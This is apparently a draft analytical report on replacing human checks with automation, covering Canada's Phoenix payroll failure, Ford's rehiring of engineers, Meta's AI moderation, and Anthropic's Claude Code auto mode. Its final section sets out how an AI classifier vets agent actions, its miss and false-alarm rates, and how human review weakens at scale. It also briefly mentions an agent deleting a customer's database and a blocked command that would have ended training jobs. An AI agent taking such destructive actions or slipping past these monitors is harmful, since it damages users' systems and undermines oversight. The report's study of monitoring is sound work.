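By June 2017 the government owed 51,000 employees $228 million, an average of almost $4,500 each. Another 59,000 had been overpaid and owed the government $295 million, an average of $5,000 each. About 49,000 people had been waiting more than a year for the pay centre to deal with at least one request. Two thirds of them had a request worth $100 or more.

Unlike an insurer's customers, public servants work inside the organization, and the government still owed them their wages. But an employee who has to borrow because her salary is late bears a cost that the payroll does not record. The government later opened an office where employees could claim such expenses, which moved part of the cost back onto its books.

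Other departments also bore some of the cost. They set up liaison offices for employees with pay problems and gave extra work to their personnel and finance staff. Correctional Service Canada, whose officers work shifts, adapted its own scheduling system to send data to Phoenix. Managers took over tasks that clerks and advisors had done, and fewer than half attended the training. Sassone found a similar shift of clerical work onto professionals in American offices, but under Phoenix a manager who approved overtime late could cause an error in someone's pay.

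### Errors that cancel out in the total

The amounts owed in June 2017 also show why a budget report is a poor way to notice pay errors. Overpayments and underpayments totaled $523 million, but the difference between them was only $67 million, or about 0.3% of the government's $22 billion annual payroll. A finance officer watching the total wage bill could have missed a failure that affected tens of thousands of people.

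Underpayments temporarily improve a department's cash position because the department keeps money it should have paid. Proper accounts would record the unpaid wages as a debt, but only once someone had identified them.

The effect could be stronger in an agency that uses software to find debts. Suppose a benefits office wrongly tells 1,000 people to repay $500 each, and 800 of them pay, for a total of $400,000. If the office records this as recovered money and counts it as a benefit of the software, its errors look like savings until people appeal. Phoenix is a weak test of this because employees know roughly what they should earn and have a reason to complain about missing pay. Someone who receives an official demand to repay an old benefit may have no records to challenge it with.

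### When the government counted the errors

The procurement department took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem, and about another year to understand it better. At the time of the 2017 audit, it was not tracking pay errors. Officials told the auditors that errors had so many causes that it was unreasonable to expect the department to measure them.

The auditors measured pay errors using the sample of employees' pay that they already used every year to check the government's financial statements. They counted late payments, overpayments and underpayments as errors. In the sample, 62% of employees were paid incorrectly at least once in 2016–17. The share with an error in a single paycheque rose from 30% in April 2016 to 51% in April 2017.

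The department could therefore have counted the errors at little extra cost. It lacked a figure because it had not tried to produce one, which is a more ordinary failure than the theory of hidden costs might suggest. Goss Gilroy found that the department's early plans listed outcomes to measure, including the cost of running the payroll, the effort required of advisors, the number of accounts each advisor handled and employees' satisfaction, but not the share of pay that was correct. It found no sign that anyone had tracked the listed outcomes either.

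The sample's first measurement dates from after the first group of departments had moved to Phoenix. The auditors could therefore show that errors became more common during the first year, but not how common they had been under the old system, when the 1,200 advisors were still in place.

Even after Public Services and Procurement Canada began publishing figures, its numbers were lower than the auditors'. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) counted 233,653 overdue transactions on 30 September 2025, affecting more than 133,000 employees. The department's figures appear in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), its briefing for a parliamentary hearing.

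| What they counted | Department | Auditors | Auditors' figure higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding requests, June 2017 | About 383,000 | 494,500 | 29% |
| Overdue transactions, late September 2025 | 186,000 | 233,653 | 26% |
| Transactions over a year old, late September 2025 | 136,000 | 155,217 | 14% |

The department's 2017 figure is calculated from the auditors' percentage, and the two counts for 2025 are six days apart. Most of the difference comes from definitions. In 2017 the department left out requests it considered duplicates or thought had no effect on pay. The auditors objected that an advisor had to open each request to find that out. In 2025 the department did not count the time it spent waiting for documents or checking its own work. The auditors counted that time because the employee was still waiting.

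The department also reports that pay accuracy averaged 98.4% at the end of 2025, while the auditors found that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25. Both figures could be right. If 98.4% of paycheques are correct and errors occur at random, an employee who receives 26 paycheques a year has about a 34% chance of at least one error. This is only a possible explanation, because the department's briefing does not define its measure. But it shows how a manager and an employee could reach different conclusions about whether the same payroll works.

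### What the repairs cost

By mid-2017 departments had hired, reassigned or planned to add almost 1,400 people to deal with pay problems, on top of the 550 in Miramichi. That was more than the number of posts the government had eliminated. Departments expected to spend $540 million over three years. Of this, $210 million was savings they were supposed to give up over the same period but now needed to keep. The other $330 million was additional.

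No central office tracked the total cost. Only the procurement department had to report its costs formally, so the auditors had to survey the other departments to arrive at their figure. Separate budgets, which make it hard for departments to see one another's errors, also hid the cost of repairing those errors.

The Government of Canada later began to publish annual figures. Its *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)* gives a total of $937.5 million.

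| Spending in 2024–25 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pay work | 166.3 |
| Extra capacity at the pay centre, satellite offices and client support | 316.2 |
| Software fixes and improvements | 224.8 |
| Extra pay staff and similar costs in departments | 146.1 |
| Everything else | 84.1 |

Excluding ordinary pay work, the government spent $771 million, about eleven times the $70 million it had hoped to save each year. Some of the software spending might have been necessary with any payroll system, so not all of the $771 million is the cost of failure. But the total excludes damages paid to employees and the work that departments put off while they dealt with pay, which are the costs hardest to see in a budget.

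iNFOnews' *Fixing problems with Phoenix payroll system cost taxpayers $5.1 billion* (2025) reports that a senior official put the cost of fixing the payroll system at $5.1 billion. Phoenix would have needed to deliver its planned annual saving for 73 years to cover that cost. The public may soon be unable to track these costs, because the Treasury Board has recommended ending public reporting of them, according to the Public Service Alliance of Canada, a union, in *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix*.

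### Whether the missing advisors caused the errors

The 2018 audit called Phoenix an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". Neither that audit nor the 2017 one examined the events that led the government to centralise the pay advisors. The audits therefore do not settle whether cutting the advisors was a mistake in itself or would have worked with better software.

Miramichi finished hiring in January 2015, more than a year before Phoenix launched. Its advisors were soon managing about 150 files each on the old system, down from 184 when advisors worked in their own departments. The 2018 audit attributes this largely to a lack of training and experience. Outstanding requests rose from about 42,000 in January 2015 to 96,000 a year later. Part of the increase came from departments still transferring their files, but the auditors found that centralisation was also adding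 to the backlog.

The centre would have needed about 1,230 advisors to serve all 184,000 employees at 150 files each, which is close to the number of posts the government had eliminated. The plan could work only if Phoenix more than doubled each advisor's output.

Lemay told the committee in 2018 that the 55 departments that had kept their advisors were doing much better than the departments that had lost theirs. About 20% of their transactions had been waiting more than 30 days, compared with 70% in the other group. The government had chosen which departments to centralise mainly by their personnel software, so it had not simply picked the ones with the most difficult pay. The two groups could still have differed in other ways, such as size or the amount of shift work.

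The pay centre's own experience is consistent with this. It assigned teams of specialists to particular departments, partly restoring the old arrangement. In three departments, the backlog fell by 30% and cases older than 30 days fell by 41%. But the centre had no comparison group and was hiring at the same time.

Other evidence points to the software. The share of employees with pay errors rose in both kinds of department. Phoenix could not automatically handle the rules for many shift workers, and it processed changes badly when someone entered them after they had taken effect. More than half of the government's transactions were at least 60 days old when they reached the system.

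The two causes made each other worse. When executives removed functions from Phoenix, advisors had to do that work by hand. A report a month before the launch listed 69 defects, and advisors were expected to work around most of them. The project was thus giving more work to people whose jobs it had already cut. Goss Gilroy heard that some executives described the software project as "replacing a giant calculator", which would explain why they thought they could easily do without the advisors.

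### Whether better accounts would have prevented it

Phoenix fits the suspicion about accounting in several respects. The department had a figure and a date for the saving but not for the value of the advisors' corrections, and it was not counting errors. Dismissing the advisors before testing the software would have been harder to justify if somebody had measured how many mistakes they caught in 2013.

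But the executives would have ignored a more complete set of accounts too, just as they ignored the information they had. They knew by July 2015 that advisors were managing 150 files instead of 200, and this alone undermined the forecast. They still kept it, hired nobody and prepared to send Miramichi another 92,000 files.

A budget target explains this better. The executives believed they had to deliver Phoenix on time and for $155 million, and Goss Gilroy heard that good news was well received while concerns were dismissed. Two of the executives later lost their performance pay for 2015–16. As in the multitask model, the executives focused on what their superiors could see, which was cost and schedule, at the expense of quality.

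The record does not show that the executives knew what would happen. Jean Goulet, who led the audits, told the committee that the executives had said they believed the system was working as intended. The auditors questioned whether the executives understood how serious the problems were. The documents can look the same whether someone cuts a check to meet a target or because they misjudge its value. Both explanations probably apply here, because a person under pressure to launch has little reason to look closely at evidence against launching.

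Information was also available from abroad, where Queensland Health, an Australian state department with 78,000 employees, had introduced a payroll system in 2010 that immediately produced large numbers of errors. The department eventually needed more than 1,000 staff and contractors and over $1.2 billion to recover. It had a comprehensive recovery plan within four months, whereas Canada still lacked a proper structure for managing its own payroll problem after 16 months.

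The government changed course once the failure was visible. In autumn 2016 and spring 2017, the Treasury Board Secretariat told departments served by the pay centre that they could keep the money they had been due to lose. The auditors had not yet published their error rates, so complaints and a growing backlog seem to have been enough to reverse the decision. By then, many experienced advisors had gone. Lemay said that the department had trouble recruiting replacements and had to train new advisors. By June 2018 it had more than 1,600 pay staff, nearly three times as many as at the launch.

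### The next payroll system

Canada's government is replacing its Phoenix pay system with Dayforce. The preliminary cost estimate is more than $4.2 billion, excluding what departments will spend on the move. The Auditor General found in 2026 that the procurement department was still working out how to measure the savings and had not planned to develop indicators of whether Dayforce would process pay more cheaply than Phoenix. The department has agreed to develop them.

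Ten years after the launch of Phoenix, people still process most pay transactions. According to its twelve monthly reports to March 2026, the pay centre processed about 1.5 million transactions and automated just under a quarter of them. The department wants AI to process more. In the transactions that auditors examined for 2024–25, roughly two thirds of errors came from mistakes in data entry and one third from delays. Faster processing would help with the delays, but software that accepts a wrong date or rank will still calculate the wrong pay.

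Officials say they have learned from Phoenix. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* acknowledges that the earlier programme cut capacity too early and did too little to track its benefits. It promises a pilot with three organisations in 2027, several pay periods in which staff compare results from the new and old systems before each group switches, and a way to return to the old system. The Phoenix executives dropped or never arranged these checks in 2015 and 2016.

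In January 2026, however, the department shortened the schedule by three years, so every department should be using Dayforce by March 2031. There is good reason to hurry, because running two payrolls at once is expensive and complicated, but the auditors warn that the shorter schedule leaves less time to test the new system and clear old errors before they move into it. The number of overdue transactions is falling, and the auditors concluded that officials were managing the project in a way that should deliver accurate pay and value for money.

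### What audits can and cannot show

Auditors and parliamentary committees can obtain evidence that researchers rarely see. Without it, outsiders would have known only that the Phoenix software was bad. The auditors and committees established when advisors received notice, what the department knew in July 2015 and which budget would have had to cover a delay.

These audits and inquiries are less reliable as evidence of motives. Nobody documented the decision to launch. Lemay had not held her post at the time and repeatedly told the committee that she could not say what her predecessor knew. Goss Gilroy relied mainly on interviews and workshops in 2017, when everyone involved knew how the project had ended. People who remembered giving a warning may have forgotten other warnings that proved wrong.

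A notorious failure also cannot show how often governments cut checks that they should have kept. Auditors choose subjects for their importance, and a payroll system that pays half of employees the wrong amount is an obvious choice. In 2018 the procurement department was managing 430 projects of its own and more than 2,400 for other departments. Some of these may have replaced clerks with software without causing trouble, and those would have attracted little attention. The 2026 audit is more useful in this respect, because the auditors examined Dayforce before anyone knew whether it would work.

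---

*Editor's note: this section covers only Phoenix. No source pages were supplied for HMRC, Robodebt or MiDAS, so I left those cases out instead of writing them from memory. They still need research, later sections should not refer back to them, and the remark about HMRC callers in the section on statistical studies currently has no source.*

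## Company cases and employer surveys

Canada's government paid for most of the Phoenix repairs itself. Companies vary in how much of the cost of their mistakes they bear, and two cases from 2026, Ford and Meta, differ widely. Ford usually pays for the repair when one of its cars has a design fault. When Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrongly deletes a post or closes an account, the user bears most of the loss. Ford has put about 350 experienced engineers on quality work because its automated systems fell short, while Meta has kept replacing human moderators with AI. This pattern is consistent with companies correcting only the errors they pay for, but the two cases differ in other ways too.

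### Whether Ford dismissed engineers for AI

Ford's executives described something less clear-cut than the replacement of engineers with AI reported by Bradley (2026) and Ziegler (2026). In *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, Bradley writes that Ford fired many of its engineers in favour of AI. In *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*, Ziegler writes that Ford hired 300 engineers after laying them off for AI. If these accounts were right, Ford would be an unusually clear example of a company that automated away a human check and regretted it.

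Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* quotes Ford executives from a call with reporters in June 2026. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and giving it the design requirements. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, and had then "brought back technical specialists".

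Neither man explained in those quotations why the specialists had left. The Next Web's *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (2026) reports that experienced workers left before they could pass on their knowledge, and calls Poon vague about the reasons. CBT News paraphrases Poon as saying that Ford "let go of" these engineers, which could mean dismissals, buyouts or a failure to keep people who wanted to leave. Poon also said that Ford had paid too little attention to engineers "that have been with us through many product cycles". This seems to include people who still worked there.

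Detroit's carmakers together cut more than 20,000 white-collar jobs. Ford has cut roughly 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, according to The Next Web, so some of the engineers may well have lost their jobs to cost cutting. But Ford's total doesn't show how many were quality engineers or whether AI was the reason.

"Rehired" is also only partly accurate. Many of the 350 were former employees, but others came from suppliers. Ford told Rosenholtz that it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent" (*Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*). In its own article about the turnaround, Ford says it hired roughly 300 veteran engineers in vehicle engineering. The 350 may include promotions or other departments.

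The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in the headlines. Ford relied more on automated systems, lost or neglected engineers who had judgement those systems lacked, and then paid for more of that judgement. Nobody has shown that a Ford manager compared the engineers' salaries with the price of software and chose the software, so the suspicion that cost accounting drove the change remains unconfirmed.

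### What Ford added and what it kept

The veteran engineers, whom Ford calls internal auditors, have no daily production duties. They run mandatory weekly reviews to look for possible failures in a design before it reaches the factory. They also train junior staff and reprogram the AI tools. In quality-cost terms, Ford increased its spending on both appraisal and prevention.

Ford also expanded its automated checks. It created a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 AI-powered tests, according to The Next Web. Its assembly lines use smartphones as cameras to inspect parts such as hoses and electrical connections. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 of these cameras are in use across 33 plants. When the software finds a fault, it alerts the operator, who can correct it before the part moves on.

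The cameras have worked out better than the rest of Ford's automation, since the company kept them while admitting that other systems had disappointed it. This is probably because checking a hose is simpler than reviewing a design. A hose is either attached or it isn't, and the operator learns within moments whether the software was right, whereas a design reviewer has to imagine how a part that meets every written requirement might still fail after years of use. Ford's accounts payable department had earlier automated a similarly narrow comparison, between orders and deliveries. In these accounts, Ford gives no catch rate for the cameras, and it is unclear how many human inspections they replaced.

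Rosenholtz suspects that Ford brought the engineers back only to train their own replacements. Ford hasn't described the jobs as temporary, but its chief executive, Jim Farley, has predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. If the engineers teach the software everything it needs, removing them later could be right. Ford would have to test the software on new designs, because software trained on past failures may miss new kinds.

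### The cost of recalls

Ford had strong financial reasons to improve quality. By mid-2024, recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year, according to Rogelberg. By July 2025 it had issued 90 recalls, the most by any carmaker in a single year. One covered nearly 700,000 vehicles at an estimated cost of $570 million, or a little over $800 per vehicle.

If each of the 350 engineers cost Ford $250,000 a year (an invented figure), together they would cost $87.5 million a year, and preventing 2% of a $4.8 billion recall bill would cover that. Ford could therefore see that hiring them was a reasonable bet without knowing precisely what share of defects they would catch.

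But Ford was already recording the same costs when it came to rely on automation. Recording them did not prevent the mistake, perhaps because recalls, which Galhotra calls a "lagging indicator", can come years after the design decisions behind them. Ford's case is closer to the capability trap than to a failure to record costs.

Ford hired the engineers over the three years to June 2026, so it began well before 2025, its record year for recalls. That timing also makes it less clear that mounting recall costs forced the company to act, though earlier recalls may have prompted the decision. In 2023, Ford put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under Galhotra. According to CBT News, he said that these teams had often worked in isolation and so caught defects late. A single manager over all of them has a reason to pay for design reviews that save money in the factory, so the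 reorganisation may have mattered as much as any figure in the accounts.

### Whether the engineers improved quality

In June 2026 Ford came first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car owners by the research firm JD Power, up from tenth a year earlier. Owners reported 152 problems per 100 Ford vehicles. The survey covers only the first 90 days of ownership, so it can't detect a part that fails in its third year.

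Recalls, which can reveal such failures, look much worse. Ford had issued 51 by late June 2026, more than twice as many as the next carmaker, covering more than 11 million vehicles, according to The Next Web. Galhotra expects the number to fall as newer designs replace older ones, but told reporters he couldn't say when. He may be right, but nobody can confirm or rule it out yet, because reviews that began recently have had little time to affect recalls.

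Farley says warranty and recall costs are already falling, by "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". Rosenholtz credits the rehired engineers for this, but in the longer quotation that Rogelberg gives, Farley doesn't credit any one group.

Ford has good reasons to value its veteran engineers, but its results can't separate their effect from that of the many other changes it made at the same time. Ford says it replaced about two thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing. According to a social media post reproduced by Transport Topics, apparently from a Ford employee, the screens and audio systems improved most. Those depend heavily on software, so the new automated tests might have contributed more to the survey result than the hardware veterans did.

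### How Meta replaced moderators

Content moderators decide whether posts and accounts break a platform's rules. Meta has long used software to handle the simplest cases and people, many of them employed by contractors, to handle others. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI for this work over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against closed accounts and reports to the police. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators.

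According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each AI system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only after it has consistently done better than current methods.

Meta shifted review work to AI faster than "the next few years" suggests. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* summarises a Financial Times report that large language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned to raise this to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of the change to 2025. If that is correct, much of the work had moved to AI before Meta announced its careful rollout.

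The Financial Times's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denies that cost is the reason and cites better quality. Whatever the motive, the saving is very easy to see, because the whole fee disappears from Meta's accounts when it lets a contract expire. The contractor's employees, not Meta's, lose their jobs.

### The employees' account and Meta's reply

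In November 2026, several unnamed Meta employees told the Guardian that the change was going badly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), one called it "really a mess" and described moderation as running on "skeleton teams". Several times, this employee had tried to raise a problem with a particular team and found that the team no longer existed. Summaries of the Guardian's report differ on the size of the cuts. Bot Mutiny reports that some teams lost up to two thirds of their staff, while Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that some kept two thirds.

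The employees said that the AI handles nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and often removes harmless posts. They also said that users find it harder to reach anyone who can correct a mistake. If so, the number of successful appeals would be a poor measure of errors, since it could fall simply because fewer users get their appeals reviewed.

Meta replied that in its latest tests, AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users can appeal, and it denied any political bias.

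Outside counts of closed accounts are inconclusive. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, documented 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the group may have received more reports as it became better known, and nobody has established how many of the incidents involved AI. Meta said that most of the Brazilian cases followed court orders or electoral rules.

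### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

The employees and the company could both be right. Suppose that human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 66 on English posts and 34 on posts in other languages. An AI system that makes 30% fewer mistakes in English and 20% more in other languages would make 46 in English and 41 in other languages, for a total of 87, or 13% fewer. But an employee who handles complaints in Arabic or Swahili would see more mistakes than before.

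The 13% may also be a rate rather than a total. If AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but makes 15% more decisions, the number of mistakes stays about the same, and it rises if AI makes even more decisions. A rise would fit one employee's worry that fast systems make mistakes on a greater scale, though it would also mean the AI was reviewing posts nobody had looked at before.

How Meta decides what counts as a mistake also matters. heise online reports that Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If the tests treat similar decisions as the right answers, a model that repeats the reviewers' misreading of a rule is scored as correct. The Financial Times's sources complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta disputes.

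Meta has reported much larger gains on narrower tasks. It says that in early tests, AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no team had caught before. These are Meta's own tests and the data are unpublished, but if the results are even roughly accurate, keeping people on those tasks would be hard to defend.

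This work also harms people who do it. Former moderators in Kenya, some paid as little as $1.50 an hour, have taken legal action against Meta and described severe mental health problems from reviewing graphic material. The human check itself causes this harm, which falls on the workers rather than the company, and automating the worst of the work reduces it.

### Meta's published error rates

Unlike the pay department that ran Phoenix, Meta publishes an error rate, reported as enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the first to include a global figure, reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reported around 91% and 92% by the end of June 2026. Removals evidently did not become less accurate on average while AI took over the reviewing,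 and they may have become more accurate on Instagram.

This is the best evidence against the employees' account, though it has gaps. The figures are global averages, so they can hide worse results in some languages. They also stop in June, five months before the Guardian's report, and cover only posts, whereas many of the complaints are about closed accounts.

Precision also doesn't count violations that the system misses. To track those, Meta estimates prevalence, or how common violating content remains. The prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models for the drop. Violent content became more common on both platforms, which Meta attributes to world events.

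The estimates of prevalence may have become less independent over the same period. In March, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that Meta was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models remove posts and judge what remains, they could miss the same violations both times, making measured prevalence too low. Changes in measurement have affected these figures before. Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to better training for the reviewers who label the samples.

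Software also produces mistakes in bursts. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. Human reviewers make many mistakes too, but seldom all at once. A company that replaces them therefore needs to monitor sudden jumps in errors as well as the quarterly average.

### Whether it matters who pays

Meta's figures for 2025 put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content, which could still mean up to 100 million for every 100 billion posts. The company knows roughly how many mistakes it makes, but most of the harm falls on others, such as a shop that loses its customers when its account is wrongly removed. Meta bears some of the cost when users leave or regulators get involved.

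A fuller count of the errors would not make the company pay for the rest, as in the invented claims office. By contrast, American law generally requires a carmaker to repair safety defects free of charge, so the carmaker bears much of the loss that would otherwise fall on owners.

The comparison between the companies is still a weak test of whether this difference explains their behaviour.

| | Ford | Meta |
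|---|---|---|
| Work given to automated systems | Quality checks on vehicles | Decisions about posts and accounts |
| Company's verdict on the systems | Not good enough without veteran engineers | Better than people on average |
| Who bears most of the error cost | Ford | Users |
| When an error comes to light | Often years later | Often at once, to the user |
| What the company did | Added both engineers and automation | Continued to replace moderators |

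Ford found its software worse than its engineers and brought in engineers, while Meta found its software better than its moderators and kept replacing them. Those findings alone could explain both decisions, regardless of who pays for the errors. But who pays may affect how hard a company looks for evidence that its finding is wrong. Ford could not ignore a recall bill in the billions, whereas nothing comparable forces Meta to check whether its software does badly in Swahili despite doing well on average.

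Meta's treatment of its engineers offers a second comparison, within one company. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarises a Reuters investigation of a plan to give much of the staff's daily work to AI agents. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40% in a year, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose by 70%. Meta itself bore these costs. On 19 May 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cancelled a second round of cuts planned for November, but the company still cut about 8,000 jobs the next day.

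Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. In July he told staff that AI agents had not improved as quickly as he had expected, which would be reason enough to stop. It is therefore unclear whether Meta chose where to hold back and where to go ahead based on whether the company or its users would suffer from the errors.

Comparing how Meta treats advertisers and ordinary users would be a better test. Meta loses revenue when it wrongly closes an advertiser's account, whereas a mistake about an ordinary user costs it little. If its AI were equally accurate for both groups but Meta kept more human reviewers for advertisers, the most likely explanation would be the revenue it loses from mistakes about them.

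Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reports that Meta was automating reviews of new products for privacy and other risks and giving product teams more say over them in 90% of cases. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, said this would simplify decisions. It probably does, but a team that wants to launch on time has less reason than an outside reviewer to dwell on what could go wrong for users.

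### Why news stories and surveys miscount failures

Ford's executives discussed their mistake in the same week that JD Power ranked the company first. Companies find it easier to admit an error they believe they have fixed, so publicised reversals probably make such errors look easier to notice and repair than they are. Failures that harm outsiders, or that nobody measures, seldom lead to a reversal and are easy to miss. Replacements that work well are also less newsworthy. A count of reversals in the press therefore can't give a failure rate, and it is unclear whether it would overstate or understate that rate.

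Press counts also repeat the mistakes in headlines. A collection of stories about AI layoffs that companies regretted would include Ford, based on Bradley and Ziegler, although Ford's own statements don't establish that it laid off anyone for AI.

Employer surveys can reach companies that never make the news, but their results depend heavily on wording. If a survey asked Ford's managers whether they had rehired staff after adopting AI, they could truthfully say yes, because many of the 350 were former employees. They might say no if it asked whether they had rehired people dismissed because of AI. Even a yes to the second question would not show that the original cut was a mistake, since demand might have grown since then.

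Survey questions about regret may also understate it, because a manager who ordered a cut has a reason to defend it, and one whose company doesn't count errors may sincerely believe there were none. A low rate of regret would mean little unless the survey also asked whether the company measures errors and who bears them. A sponsor that sells recruitment services or software for monitoring AI benefits from a high rate, while one that sells automation benefits from a low one. Either can get the rate it prefers by choosing the questions or respondents, without falsifying an answer.

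Rogelberg mentions a much-contested 2025 MIT study in which only 5% of companies were getting a meaningful return from their trials of generative AI. Low returns are not evidence that companies have removed too many human checks. They might even mean that companies have kept them, since a trial can make little money because people still check everything the software produces.

---

*Editor's note: this section covers only Ford and Meta. No source pages were supplied for TD Bank, Boeing, a long-running replacement of human checks or any employer survey, so I left those out instead of writing from memory. The 32% and 19% rehiring figures remain untraced and should not be used until someone finds their origin. The Guardian, Financial Times and Reuters reports on Meta are cited through other outlets' summaries. The section on office studies says that Ford brought back quality engineers "in 2026";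 this should read "over the three years to 2026".*

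## Human checks inside AI laboratories

Ford and Meta have published little about what their human checkers used to catch. The AI laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed more, including some embarrassing errors. Both rely heavily on their own AI agents, so they have had to decide sooner than most organisations which human checks to keep. Their documents from 2026 cover four checks: approving an agent's actions, reviewing the code it writes, rating a model's output, and testing a model for safety before release. Both companies sell agents, so they benefit when customers trust agents to work with less supervision.

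### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, originally asked for the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative called auto mode, in which an AI system classifies actions as safe or dangerous and decides whether to allow them (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions.

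Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the tool checks an agent's actions. It allows some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, without a check. Most other actions go to a quick filter that is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower step reasons about the action and can still allow it. A blocked agent looks for a safer way to do the task, and after repeated blocks the tool hands the decision back to the user.

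Anthropic's main argument for the change is that people were barely checking. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve well over nine in ten requests. That rate alone proves little, because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused about one in seven of these commands, while the classifier blocked almost nine in ten. Testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

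The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own files at risk, so they may have read less carefully than they would at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

The published counts also show that these testers would have added little as a second check. They caught about one in twenty of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about one in seven of those it blocked. This suggests that the testers' errors are somewhat correlated with the classifier's, although the first figure is based on only six commands.

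Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of those with human approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures don't show which mode has more serious harm overall, because Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flag each kind of session. If they flagged 1% of sessions with human approval and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode (0.072% of all sessions, compared with 0.063%).

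An earlier test, on actions from Anthropic's own staff, was less favourable to the classifier, which let through about one in six dangerous actions. The test had only 52 such actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in ten to three in ten. The 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

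The quick filter alone would have missed fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The slower step cut these false alarms to 0.4% but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions, which resembles cutting a review team to save its wages. However, it measured both the misses and the false alarms first and published the result, so the choice can't be due to missing records.

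Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes for colleagues to review. Those customers may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic doesn't report how many hours auto mode saves.

When an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer bears most of the loss. Anthropic shares some of the risk because it uses auto mode by default for its own programming. In one internal case, auto mode's classifier blocked commands that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Software can log every command it blocks, so automating a check can make prevented errors easier to count.

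Instead of removing approvals, a firm could respond to inattentive users by asking them to approve fewer, more meaningful decisions. Users reject about four in ten of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. Some of them presumably just want a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes, but it suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for users who had been checking every action carefully.

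### Reviewing AI-written code

Faster approvals create more work for the people who review the finished code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) considers organisations with large, interconnected code bases, where review capacity was scarce even before agents began proposing changes. More computing gives a firm more proposed changes, but not more hours from experienced reviewers.

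Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for review and receives 100 patches, so each gets 24 minutes. If auto mode brings 25% more patches, each gets about 19 minutes. If agents triple the number, each gets 8 minutes. The records would then show 300 human approvals a week instead of 100, which would make oversight appear to have tripled even though reviewers spent a third as long on each patch.

Jarmak opens with a case where an agent's code has passed its tests and a reviewer is looking at a short list of the changes. The run appears successful, but the record may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. A count of approvals has the same limitation because it includes both careful readings and clicks. Jarmak also distinguishes a review that can stop the change from one that only records an objection, which can be a check in name only even if the reviewer reads every line.

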